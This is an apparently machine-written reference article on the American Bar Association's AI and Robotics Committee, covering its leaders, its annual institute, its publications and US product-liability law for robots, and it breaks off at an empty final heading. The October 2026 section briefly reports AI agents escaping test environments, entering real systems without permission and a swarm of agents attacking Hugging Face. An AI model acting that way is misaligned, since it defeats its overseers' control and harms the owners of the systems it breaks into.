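# The American Bar Association's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee

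## What the committee is and who runs it

The Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee is a volunteer group of lawyers within the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of U.S. lawyers. It belongs to the ABA's Science & Technology Law Section (SciTech) and focuses on the law relating to AI systems and robots. The Section created the committee in the 2007-08 bar year (the ABA's working year, which starts in late summer), about fifteen years before ChatGPT made AI an everyday matter for law firms.

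The states, not the ABA, license lawyers. The ABA's policies are not law, and courts and legislatures may follow or ignore them. Several ABA bodies work on AI under similar names and with some of the same people, so it matters a good deal who speaks for whom within the association.

### The association, the Section and its committees

ABA members join sections according to their field. Joanne Charles, who chaired SciTech's membership and diversity committee, gave the number of sections as 35 in The SciTech Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an issue of the Section's quarterly magazine. SciTech has a chair, a chair-elect, a vice chair, a secretary, a budget officer, a council and two delegates to the House of Delegates, the ABA's policy-making body. The committees are below the officers. Each covers one subject, and members use it to meet, put on programmes and make contacts.

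In 2024, any ABA member could join the Section for $60 a year and its committees and email lists at no extra charge. Law students are welcome too, and the Section has a committee to recruit them. The ABA Science & Technology Law Section's *SciTech Webinars, CLE, and Events* page for that summer invited all members to the Section's governance meetings. Populer's *ABA Science & Technology Law Section*, an undated copy of the Section's social-media profile, lists more than 5,000 members. That figure is best treated as rough, and it covers the whole Section without showing how many members are active in the AI committee.

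The stated mission of the ABA Science & Technology Law Section is leadership on new issues where law meets science and technology, sound policy and public understanding of those issues, and the professional development of its members. Laura Possessky, a lawyer at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, chaired the Section in 2023-24, its fiftieth year. In *Message from the Chair*, Possessky (2023) recalled early work on subjects as varied as the right to die, experiments with prisoners and the commercial use of space. In the 1970s the Section also argued for a federal "science court" to handle technical disputes, such as those over the Concorde airliner, nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA.

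The AI committee is therefore one of many. Some of the others cover closely related subjects: Big Data, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), Information Security, E-Privacy Law and Homeland Security. Others, such as Life Sciences or Scientists and the Social Good, are less closely related. The technical committees' subjects inevitably overlap. A delivery robot that films the street and sends the pictures to a server could fall under four of them at once, and lawyers in the field commonly belong to several.

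None of these committees can commit the ABA to anything. According to the notice in The SciTech Lawyer, an article is the opinion of its authors and editors, and it becomes a position of the ABA or the Section only if the association adopts it under its bylaws. Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI* explains that the House of Delegates develops the association's policy. The Section prepared the report behind Resolution 112, a 2019 text on AI in legal practice, but the House's vote made the resolution ABA policy. A committee co-chair who gives a talk or writes an article does so as an individual lawyer.

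### How it began, and what it is called

The committee appears to date from 2007 or 2008. The best evidence is *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), by the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, which describes SciTech's committee of 2007-08 as the first AI committee in the ABA. It does not give the committee's full name, but the date fits the biography of Stephen Wu, a technology lawyer in San Jose, California. Wu helped found the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee in 2007, according to his speaker's biography in INBLF's *A Virtual ZOOM and RECORDED Program Schedule*, published by a network of law firms for an April 2020 webinar.

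From 1997 to 2001, Wu was an in-house lawyer at VeriSign, where he managed the policies behind the company's digital certificates, the electronic credentials that computers use to verify identities. He then co-chaired the Section's Information Security Committee from 2001 to 2004 and sat on the Section's governing council from 2004 to 2007, according to INBLF's *Silicon Valley Law Group*, a profile of his firm. The AI committee came next, and in 2010-11 Wu chaired the whole Section. *Stephen Wu*, a biography from Santa Clara University's law school, also credits him with helping to found the Section's Internet of Things, Big Data and Homeland Security committees.

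According to the biographies, Wu helped found the committee, but they do not name the other founders or describe the committee's original aims. His 2020 webinar gives some idea of how he saw the field by then. It covered contracts for buying and selling robots, compliance, liability, privacy and the policies a company needs before it uses an AI system.

In the spring 2024 issue of The SciTech Lawyer, Possessky's message as chair referred to the work of "our Artificial Intelligence and Scientists and the Social Good Committees", omitting robotics. This was almost certainly shorthand rather than a change of name, since an article by the Law Student Engagement Committee in the same issue uses "AI and Robotics Committee". The longer name was also in use five years earlier. *Drew Simshaw CV* (Simshaw, 2026) lists a January 2019 webinar for the "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committees"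 of the Santa Clara County and American Bar Associations.

That entry uses the plural, and a county bar association in Silicon Valley did have a committee with the same name. The two committees held a joint event at the offices of Wu's firm. Within the ABA, the Business Law Section also has a subcommittee on AI and robotics. Lois Mermelstein, a patent lawyer who was SciTech's vice chair in 2023-24, co-chaired that subcommittee and served as the section's liaison to SciTech. The Intellectual Property Law Section has had its own AI and machine-learning task force. In a lawyer's biography, "the ABA's AI committee" may refer to any of these groups.

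### Who has led it

In spring 2024 the committee had three co-chairs: Matthew Henshon, George A. Long and Luke Rushing. Their names appear in the law students' article because they had recently held a "fireside chat" with students on topics ranging from AI in law school to AI and the human conquest of space. Henshon, a founding partner of the Boston firm Henshon Klein, edited that issue of the magazine, and Rushing co-wrote its article on lawsuits over generative AI.

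Henshon was also the Section's secretary at the time, and the nominating committee had nominated him for vice chair for 2024-25. That slate moved four officers up one step: chair-elect to chair, vice chair to chair-elect, secretary to vice chair, and budget officer to secretary. If the Section has kept the same order of promotion, Henshon, a former co-chair of the AI committee, became the Section's chair in the second half of 2026. This is inferred from the slate, not from a record of his appointment.

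The public record of the committee's leaders ends in 2024. No roster for 2025-26 or later has turned up, so the present leaders can't be named with confidence. For earlier years, ABA pages and law-firm biographies mention members and a founder, but they don't provide a dated list of chairs or name any vice chairs. Wu's formal position is also somewhat unclear. AIPLA's *Wu, Stephen*, a biography from an association of intellectual property lawyers, lists him as a member of the committee and, separately, as chair of the Institute.

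### The Institute's planners

The Institute is the Section's annual two-day Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute, a conference that counts towards the continuing legal education (CLE) most states require lawyers to complete to keep their licences. Its name is almost identical to the committee's, which is probably the most common source of confusion.

The Institute has its own planning group. In *Open Forum*, a Meetup invitation, Wu wrote as the Institute's chair that its "program committee" was planning the October 2021 conference and asked readers which topics it should cover. In another Meetup notice, the planners asked for suggestions for topics and keynote speakers for 2025, when they had ten hours of sessions to fill. Wu was chair by April 2020 and was still chair in December 2023. Other members of the AI committee may well sit on the program committee, but Wu is the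 only person recorded as belonging to both.

The SciTech Section hosts the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute. Alston & Bird's *2026 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* (2026), a law firm's notice that two of its partners are speaking there, names SciTech as host of the conference on 12-13 October 2026 and does not mention the committee. The Intellectual Property Law Section joined SciTech as a host in 2024. The Institute's audience is also much broader than a committee's membership. *AI and Robotics 2022* (2022) addressed lawyers, company decision-makers, government officials, judges, educators and students. A talk at the Institute is therefore evidence of what the Section chose to teach, but only weak evidence of what the committee thinks.

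### The AI Task Force

Unlike the committee, the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body, created by an ABA president and drawing on the whole association. Mary Smith launched it in August 2023 at the annual meeting in Denver, as one of her first acts in office. Its three jobs were to address AI's effect on the legal profession and its ethics, offer guidance on trustworthy development and use of AI, and identify ways of dealing with AI's risks.

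The idea, though, had developed among SciTech people. Lucy Thomson, a past chair of the Section, had worked with AI experts from across the ABA on Resolution 604, the AI policy that the House of Delegates adopted in February 2023. According to ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*, she and Possessky later began talking with Smith, then president-elect, about a task force for the whole association. Smith asked them to consider whether it would be a good idea. They were enthusiastic, and Thomson recalled working with Smith for several months on its scope, people and subjects.

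Thomson, a past chair of the Section, became its chair. She had been a career attorney at the US Department of Justice and later a senior principal engineer at the technology company CSC. She had sat since 2004 in the House of Delegates, which votes on ABA policy, and in 2023-24 she was one of SciTech's two delegates. Possessky became a vice chair of the task force the same year she chaired the Section. Cynthia Cwik, another past Section chair and a former partner at the law firms Jones Day and Latham & Watkins, was also a vice chair and led the working groups on governance, legal education and the challenges of generative AI. Wu sat on the advisory council.

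The task force was more than a SciTech project. It began with 17 members, 13 advisory council members and seven special advisers, and by August 2024 it had 50 people in all, including judges, academics and a former Secretary of Homeland Security. Two of its vice chairs were known for work outside SciTech, James Sandman in legal aid and Ted Claypoole as editor of the Business Law Section's 2019 book on AI. The task force could not state ABA policy either. Its 2024 report opens with a notice that neither the House of Delegates nor the Board of Governors had reviewed or approved the views in it.

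The four people who link these bodies held the following posts. A dash means no role appears in the sources, though the person may have held one.

| Person | Section | Committee | Institute | AI Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Wu | Chair, 2010-11 | Helped found it in 2007; member | Chair by April 2020, and still in December 2023 | Advisory council |
| Lucy Thomson | Past chair; delegate in 2023-24 | – | Speaker, 2023 | Chair |
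| Cynthia Cwik | Past chair | – | Speaker, 2022 and 2023 | Vice chair |
| Laura Possessky | Chair, 2023-24 | – | – | Vice chair |

Of the four, only Wu has a documented place on the AI committee, so the task force had much closer ties to the Section and its past chairs than to the committee. The task force's first report lists none of the committee's three 2024 co-chairs as members.

In practice, these groups could overlap within a single event. In December 2023, Wu announced an online talk on Meetup in which Thomson and Possessky would explain the new task force. The notice did not mention the AI committee. Wu offered the talk as a benefit for Section members and signed the notice as both chair of the Institute and an adviser to the task force.

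The task force closed in December 2025 after two years, according to *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025), which dates its launch to May 2023, three months earlier than the ABA does. Its work passed to the ABA Center for Innovation, which is to be the association's central resource on AI for the profession, according to ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) gave the same account of the handover. The Center, rather than SciTech or its AI committee, therefore took over the job of keeping AI guidance together for the whole ABA.

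## The annual institute, webinars and publications

The Institute is the centre of the Section's teaching on AI. The Section also runs webinars and publishes a magazine, a law journal, newsletters and books. Very little of this carries the committee's name, although the committee's leaders contribute as speakers, editors and authors.

### Planners, speakers and credit

Volunteers plan the Institute. They have included Wu, whom Legal News calls its founder and chair; Ted Claypoole, a partner at the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson; and Ruth Hill Bro, a privacy lawyer who chaired the Section in 2008-09. Bro's biography in *AI and Robotics 2022* lists planning work on six Internet of Things institutes since 2015 and three AI and robotics institutes since 2019, so the Section had been running this kind of conference for several years before it started one on AI.

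The planners collected topics at forums that were open to outsiders. A 2025 Meetup notice invited anyone interested in how AI, robotics and law intersect, so people don't seem to have needed ABA membership to propose a topic. But Wu had already put the overlap of AI and cybersecurity on the agenda before the 2021 forum.

The speakers have varied backgrounds. In 2022 they included Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress; Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security; and Reva Schwartz, who led research on bias in AI at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer whose laboratory had built a self-driving DeLorean that can drift around corners, also spoke. Law-firm partners made up the largest group.

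The biography of Rafael Baca, a patent and privacy lawyer who spoke at the Institute in 2022, describes him as a chair of the ABA's "Artificial Intelligence & Robotics and Big Data Committees". This adds a name to the sparse record of the committee's leaders. Baca was promoting a "Digital Deputy Act" on the responsible use of software and data, which the biography calls a personal project. His talk shows that a committee leader taught at the Institute, but not that the committee chose the programme.

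Most lawyers must earn continuing legal education (CLE) credit, which gives them a practical reason to attend. Recent Institutes have offered about ten hours of credit over two days, including some in legal ethics. The organisers of the 2022 online Institute advertised eight hours "for the price you might pay for one or two". For 2026 the American Bar Association gave groups of three or more a 20% discount and offered special rates to students, academics, government staff and in-house counsel (lawyers employed directly by a company). It also sold sponsorships to exhibitors and law firms.

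### Eight Institutes in under seven years

The first Institute took place at Santa Clara University's law school in California on 9-10 January 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* (2020), an event notice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Section held another online that October, which is why the 2026 conference could be the "8th annual" one less than seven years after the first.

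| Institute | Date | Place | CLE hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9-10 January 2020 | Santa Clara | – |
| Second | October 2020 | Online | – |
| Third | October 2021 | – | – |
| Fourth | 10-11 October 2022 | Online | 8 |
| Fifth | 9-10 October 2023 | Santa Clara | – |
| Sixth | 14-15 October 2024 | Santa Clara | 10 |
| Seventh | 13-14 October 2025 | Santa Clara | Up to 10.5 |
| Eighth | 12-13 October 2026 | Santa Clara | Up to 10 |

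A dash marks a detail that the public notices do not specify. The university's High Tech Law Institute hosted from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 notices name the Datta Center for High Tech Law as host, which appears to be the same centre under a new name.

### How the subjects changed

The January 2020 programme covered contracts, lawsuits, compliance and data protection, followed by self-driving cars, medical care, financial services and the workplace. It also included a session on the ethics of "robolawyering". In October 2020 a panel took its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. According to Neal Gerber Eisenberg's *Unsafe at Any Speed?* (2020), the panel discussed how much a business should spend on AI safety programmes.

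In 2022 the organisers were still explaining to lawyers what AI was. In their invitation they gave the examples of face recognition on phones, spam filters and the software that sorts documents in a lawsuit. They recommended robots for work that is "dull, dirty, dangerous, or dear", and promised to teach key technical concepts. Robotics 24/7's *The American Bar Association will host a virtual event* (2022) lists sessions on machine learning, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and lab-grown brains. One speaker, Francesca Puppo, recorded electrical activity in brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells.

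OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, and the next programme reflected it. Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & ROBOTICS 2023* (2023) listed deepfakes, fraud and the ethics of using generative AI in legal practice among the main subjects. In 2024 the planners split part of the conference into two tracks for the first time, one on intellectual property and the other on data protection. They also added prompt engineering, or how to word instructions to an AI model. Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & ROBOTICS 2024* (2024) also included "trusting electronic agents" as a topic.

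Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & Robotics National Institute* (2025) listed agentic AI first among the topics and called it "the hot new buzzword". Agentic AI systems plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. The programme also covered AI that reads or shapes human emotions, and whether AI would replace humans. A track called AI in Practice, on contracts, policies and AI-drafted documents, replaced the data protection track.

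The host's summary afterwards had a different emphasis. Santa Clara Law's *HTLI Hosts the 7th Annual ABA AI and Robotics Institute on Campus* (2025) highlighted generative AI, copyright, licensing, risk management and legal ethics, and did not mention agents. It is a short thank-you note, so the omission proves little, but it fits the pattern of the programmes, in which the headline subject changes almost every year while most of the hours still go to contracts, intellectual property, data and ethics.

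### October 2026 and superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability in most fields, became the headline topic of the eighth Institute. Wu, as chair, called its danger "the most important story in the world right now". The ABA's event page quotes this sentence from an ABA press release. On 22 September 2026 Legal News, a Michigan group of legal newspapers, published what is very probably that release or a light edit of it. It includes the same sentence and a longer statement in which Wu said the bar and the public must understand superintelligence for the sake of "national and global preparedness".

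The event page's argument was based on the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, whom it later mistakenly calls "Mr. Moxon". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) both give his name as Coxon. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

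The ABA's summary of the episode is broadly accurate but omits some qualifications. It says "the people building AI" believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Fortune's account, Coxon warned that some of those people believe it could threaten human life by then. The unnamed "scientific lead" who agreed with him is Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve it. The ABA left out his statement that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%.

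The event page also refers to attacks by AI agents that escaped human safeguards, hacked into systems and covered up what they had done. A Fortune report supports the first two claims but does not mention a cover-up. According to the report, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other in the summer of 2026 that models under test had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

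Wu was promoting his own conference, and his claim about the world's most important story is his opinion, not ABA policy. But others shared his alarm. In the week of Coxon's resignation, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lawyers for AI companies, or for companies that depend on them, had good reason to want an hour on what such a law might look like.

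The planners scheduled that hour for late on the first afternoon and named the panel "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I don't want to do that", after a line spoken by the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL actually says "I'm afraid I can't do that"; the panel's wording makes the refusal open. The speakers were to be Wu, Mark Nitzberg (spelled "Nitberg" in the announcement) of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Susan Kennedy, a philosopher at Santa Clara.

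According to Legal News, the panel planned to start with an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panelists would explain how the agents had coordinated the attack and what a far more powerful AI might do. They would then discuss the dilemma that a company or country that slows down for safety may fall behind others that don't. They planned to finish with current and possible legislation to guide the development of superintelligent AI.

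Superintelligence was the announced theme, but only this panel has it as its main subject in the published descriptions. Most of the rest was work that a business lawyer would recognise. Alston & Bird describes a first-day panel on meeting the demands of AI regulation, governance and data, with its partner Cynthia Cole. Attendees could also choose between two tracks, each with three one-hour sessions:

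| AI in Practice | Intellectual Property |
|---|---|
| How AI and robotics are changing mergers and acquisitions | Copyright and other litigation risks |
| AI in the courtroom and in judges' chambers | Deepfakes and content creation in entertainment |
| A crisis exercise, with AI as both problem and solution | Automating patent, copyright and trademark work, with demonstrations |

The crisis session appears to be the one Alston & Bird lists for Kim Peretti, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor who had also spoken in 2022. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an emergency as new facts arrive. The fictional company makes a general AI tool and has to respond to threats to its customers, such as weaknesses in its agents. Other sessions over the two days covered humanoid robots in the home, liability for agents, social media lawsuits and what judges expect of lawyers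 who use AI. Senior in-house lawyers had their own roundtable.

All these descriptions were written before the conference. No published account of what the speakers said has been found, so it is unclear which legal measures, if any, the superintelligence panel favoured.

### Webinars

The Section's webinars are shorter and more introductory. On 30 June 2022 it ran one on the Internet of Things, AI and robots, which was billed as "appetizer-size coverage" for lawyers in any field. According to the American Bar Association's *IoT and AI/Robotics* (2022), Bro introduced the subject, Lucy Thomson and Christopher Suarez discussed connected devices, and Wu and Claypoole discussed AI and robots. All four discussants had planned the Section's institutes and three had edited ABA books on the subjects, so the webinar partly served to advertise the longer, more expensive institutes and books.

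Lawyers can learn the subject from the recording, but they get no CLE credit for watching it, so it doesn't count toward a state's requirement.

Another one-hour webinar, in July 2024, covered how lawyers can use generative AI without breaching their ethical duties. The ABA Science & Technology Law Section also runs *Taste of SciTech*, a free series for its members, and keeps the recordings and slides for those who miss it. The notices for these Section programmes don't mention any role for the committee. The best-documented webinar under the committee's own name is still the one it shared with its Santa Clara County namesake in January 2019, which is listed in Drew Simshaw's CV.

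### The magazine, the journal and the newsletters

Members of the Section receive its quarterly magazine, The SciTech Lawyer. In 2024 non-members could subscribe for $75 a year, $15 more than American Bar Association (ABA) members paid to join the Section. Lawyers volunteer the articles, and the ABA tells them on its publications page that writing will benefit their professional reputation.

The magazine's spring 2024 issue, for example, was about AI. Its six main articles cover AI in the courts, the patchwork of AI laws and standards, malpractice risks from deepfakes, privacy, lawsuits over generative AI, and ChatGPT in law school. In her opening message, Possessky called for regulation to ensure responsible and transparent use of AI. She quoted Albert Einstein's 1940 warning that, in a society bent on war and conquest, technology is as dangerous as a razor in the hands of a small child.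 None of the six titles refers to superintelligence or AI agents, which suggests how much the Institute's agenda changed over the next two and a half years.

Alain Norman's article on the courts summarises three podcasts that the American Association for the Advancement of Science made for judges with NIST funding. The first was about risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to suffer or cause harm. A judge might consult one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The experts pointed out that no standard governs which facts go into a score, and that a seemingly neutral fact can introduce bias. A postcode, for instance, can be a proxy for wealth. They thought a judge must still weigh the drawbacks and benefits of acting on a score.

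The second podcast covered software that searches documents by concept, so that a search for "happy" can also find passages about satisfaction. The third asked whether AI might replace judges. Norman reports in The SciTech Lawyer that the experts expected AI to decide only minor disputes, where the parties agree on the facts or little money is at stake, and wanted a right of appeal to a human. This view was cautious even for 2024, and it was based on panel discussions from a project that began in 2022, before ChatGPT.

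Besides Henshon and Rushing, two of the committee's co-chairs, the issue involved Bruce de'Medici, who wrote on deepfakes, and Lisa Lifshitz, one of the magazine's assistant editors. Both had spoken at the 2022 Institute. A fairly small circle of lawyers evidently contributes to both the conference and the magazine. However, the Section published the issue, which does not credit the committee with planning it.

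The Section also produces a quarterly scholarly journal, Jurimetrics, with the Center for Law, Science & Innovation at Arizona State University's law school. Gary Marchant, the centre's faculty director and another of the 2022 speakers, studies the governance of new technologies from genomics to AI. The committee has no documented role in the journal.

Newsletters are the only regular publication that belongs to the committees themselves. The Section sends its members a quarterly electronic newsletter that includes the latest committee issues. An AI and Robotics Committee newsletter would be the most direct evidence of what the committee's members were thinking in a given year, but no issue has turned up.

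### Books

The ABA's books on AI come from more than one of its sections. Claypoole's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines* (2019) was a Business Law Section project. That same year, SciTech published *The Internet of Things: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies*, edited by Thomson, Suarez and Cynthia Cwik. A 2024 ABA book, *Artificial Intelligence: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies*, has the same subtitle as the Internet of Things book and looks like its successor. The 2025 Institute's organisers called it a bestseller and offered attendees the chance to meet its authors.

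The Section's list also includes *Automated Vehicle Law*, on liability, regulation and data security for self-driving vehicles. The notices for these books credit individual editors or the Section, not the committee.

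## Liability, product safety and autonomous machines

When a robot or an AI system injures someone in the United States, ordinary tort law determines who pays, not a special AI regime. Tort law covers civil wrongs and differs from state to state. Most claims rely on negligence or strict product liability, both of which developed around machines that did much the same thing every day.

Stephen Wu has the longest documented record on the subject of any committee member. He presented a paper on it in 2013 at We Robot, a robotics law conference. In 2019 he wrote chapters on robot product liability and connected vehicles for ABA publications, according to Business Law Today's *Stephen S. Wu*. The robot chapter is in the Business Law Section's book on AI, not a committee publication. Wu advises technology companies and writes mainly for companies that expect to be sued.

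### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the maker owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. The jury compares the maker's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution isn't negligent, even if its robot injures someone.

Strict product liability turns on the condition of the product. In *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (2015), Wu lists what most states that accept this kind of claim require:

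- The defendant sold the product.
- The defendant is in the business of selling such products.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands.
- It reached the user without substantial change.
- The defect caused the injury.

The injured person does not have to prove carelessness and can sue almost any business in the supply chain, from the parts maker to the shop.

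Software fits parts of this list badly. Jones Day's *Mitigating Product Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identified as a threshold question whether an AI system is a product, to which strict liability applies, or a service, to which only negligence applies. The requirement of "no substantial change" is also hard to apply. A toaster stays the same after it is sold, but a year later a home robot may have received a dozen updates and learned its owner's habits. If the maker sent the update that caused the accident, it can hardly blame someone else for the change. It has a better argument if the owner taught the robot something dangerous.

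### Design, manufacture and warning

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* gives the example of a faulty sensor in a self-driving car. Bad code is harder to classify as a manufacturing defect, because every copy of a program is normally identical. If the program is dangerous in one car, it is probably dangerous in all of them, which makes it a design problem.

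Courts sometimes infer a manufacturing defect from the malfunction itself, as *Balancing Liabilities in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2017) explains. That inference is weaker for a system that learns, because a strange manoeuvre may mean that something broke, or that the software worked as its engineers intended but met a situation they hadn't foreseen. But an injured person doesn't always need to find the exact defect. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, points out that in earlier cases where faulty software killed people, lawyers established fault without identifying the faulty line of code.

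The Toyota "sudden acceleration" cases, which Wu discusses at length, show how much can depend on disputed software evidence. Drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own. Government investigators found no evidence that a design or implementation flaw was responsible. But in an Oklahoma trial, the software expert Michael Barr testified that a malfunction had made one car accelerate. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to the driver and the family of a passenger who died. Toyota settled that case before the jury could consider punitive damages, and paid $1.6 billion to settle other owners' claims for financial loss.

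A design defect makes every unit of a product unsafe. Wu lists five tests that U.S. courts use, and two of them show why design defects can be hard to judge in autonomous machines. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but few people have settled expectations of a humanoid robot. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the injured person usually tries to show that another design would have prevented the accident. For a conventional car, that design might include a stronger fuel tank, but for a trained model, an engineer may have to retrain it and show that the new version avoids this accident without causing different ones.

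Wu's example of a deliberate design choice involves a car that can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If a programmer decided in advance which one the car should hit, that motorcyclist could sue over the decision. In some states, a manufacturer can argue that no safer design was feasible at the time of sale. AI improves so quickly that whether this defence works could depend on a difference of a few months in the date of sale.

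The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. The maker of a self-driving car might not tell the owner clearly on which roads or in what weather the system works, or the maker of a home robot might not explain when the machine could topple over or grip too hard. But a maker can give a useful warning only about behaviour it can foresee. A general warning that a robot may act unexpectedly is true of most learning systems and gives the owner almost nothing to act on.

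Jeffrey Gurney's *Automated Vehicle Law*, the Section's book on the subject, covers criminal law as well as civil liability. The Blackwell's synopsis describes automated vehicles as one of the legal profession's first serious encounters with AI. Gary Marchant, who spoke at the 2022 Institute, has written about proving defects in self-driving cars. Marchant (2020) covers disengagement reports, which record when a car's automated system handed over control or a test driver took it back. These reports may help show what a manufacturer knew before an accident.

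### How much safety is enough

In October 2020, the litigator Tonya Newman moderated the Institute's panel on safety spending, which dealt with the standard of care. According to her firm, Neal Gerber Eisenberg, the speakers also discussed how sellers and buyers could reduce their product liability risk, but the firm's notice doesn't include their answers. Wu had given his own answers in 2019, in *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*.

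Wu's argument starts with angry jurors, and his standard example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford knew an $11 part could prevent this, but calculated that fitting it would cost more than the value of the lives it would save. The jury awarded a badly burned 13-year-old boy more than $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The courts later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

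Wu concludes from this that a company should do more than the industry minimum. Jurors may suspect that the industry set the minimum too low, and they expect a maker to know more about its product than an ordinary person would. He recommends starting with a risk analysis that covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The maker then changes the design, starting with the most serious risks, and follows recognised standards such as ISO 26262 for the electronic systems in cars. It also keeps records throughout, because jurors may dismiss a witness's account of a safety programme as self-serving if no document from the time supports it.

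This is sensible advice, though his evidence about jurors comes largely from a 2004 article in a magazine for defence lawyers. But to a jury, the risk analysis that proves a maker's diligence can look much like Ford's calculation. The phrase "more than the minimum" also gives a company no way to judge when to stop spending.

### The arithmetic of a safety fix

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand set out one limit on the precautions a party must take. Under his test, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

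In a hypothetical case, a company sells a home robot that has a 3% chance of causing a $20 million loss. A safety fix would cost $300,000 and reduce the chance to 1%.

- Expected loss without the fix: 3% of $20 million, or $600,000.
- Expected loss with the fix: 1% of $20 million, or $200,000.
- Expected saving: $400,000, or $100,000 more than the fix costs.

Leaving out the fix therefore suggests negligence but doesn't prove it, since the jury still decides what reasonable care required. If the fix had cost $500,000, the same arithmetic would favour the maker in a negligence case, but the maker could still lose under strict liability. A jury using the consumer-expectations test might find the robot less safe than its buyers had a right to expect, whatever the fix cost.

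For a new kind of robot, nobody knows the 3% or the 1%. The company can still work out that the fix pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 1.5 percentage points. If its engineers think the true reduction is between half a point and four points, the expected saving is between $100,000 and $800,000, and the formula gives no clear answer. What the company did to narrow that range then matters much more. A maker that ran tests, looked at near misses and wrote down its reasons is in a far better position than one that picked the lowest estimate to save money.

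The size of the loss may be just as uncertain. Wu warns that a defect or cyberattack could affect every copy of a robot at once, and imagines all the centrally controlled cars in New York crashing at the same time. In the illustration, if a faulty update could cause five $20 million accidents instead of one, a reduction of only 0.3 points would justify the fix.

### Sharing the loss

The company that puts its name on a robot is rarely the only possible defendant. The 2026 Institute listed mass-market, AI-driven robots among its topics, and the 2025 one covered risk mitigation for robots and "physical AI", but the public programmes don't include the speakers' arguments. In a July 2026 article for the trade magazine CLM, Ian Stewart, a Los Angeles lawyer with no documented role in the committee, named four parties that could be liable: the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model that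 does the robot's reasoning, the company that put the system together, and the owner who gave it an ambiguous spoken command. *CLM Magazine Publishes Stewart on Legal Risks of Humanoid Robots in Homes* (2026), published by his firm, Wilson Elser, quotes his view that the U.S. has no coherent regulatory framework for these devices.

Who controlled the machine is likely to matter a lot in dividing the blame. Jones Day expected courts to ask whether the user controlled it or the AI controlled it completely. Wu points out that a maker can't defend itself by saying a passenger drove carelessly if the car was driving itself. The maker could still blame a pedestrian who ran out too quickly for any machine to react, or an owner who tampered with the sensors.

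Suppose the $20 million accident in the illustration happens, and visitors to the owner's home are hurt. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the maker, 30% on the software supplier and 20% on the owner, who had switched off a safety feature. Their shares are $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. If the maker has $8 million of insurance, the insurer pays that and the maker pays the remaining $2 million. The owner probably doesn't have $4 million. In some states the visitors could collect the missing money from the maker or the supplier, so a company can end up paying more than its own share. The maker and supplier may also have agreed in their contract that one will reimburse the other.

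Crowell & Moring's *Show Me the Money* (2020) lists an Institute panel devoted to insurance on 14 October 2020 but does not summarize it. Wu's 2019 chapter explains that new robots are hard to insure because insurers base premiums on past losses, and new robots have no loss history. He expected insurers to start by borrowing figures from similar conventional products and writing individual policies for each manufacturer. He expected standard, cheaper policies to follow as more insurers entered the market.

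His own New York scenario suggests why that could take a while. Insurers can spread the cost of ordinary car crashes because one driver's mistake doesn't usually make thousands of others crash, but identical software can fail everywhere on the same day. A careful insurer would ask how the maker tests updates, and might demand the $300,000 fix before agreeing to cover the robot.

### Chatbots, attachment and the courts

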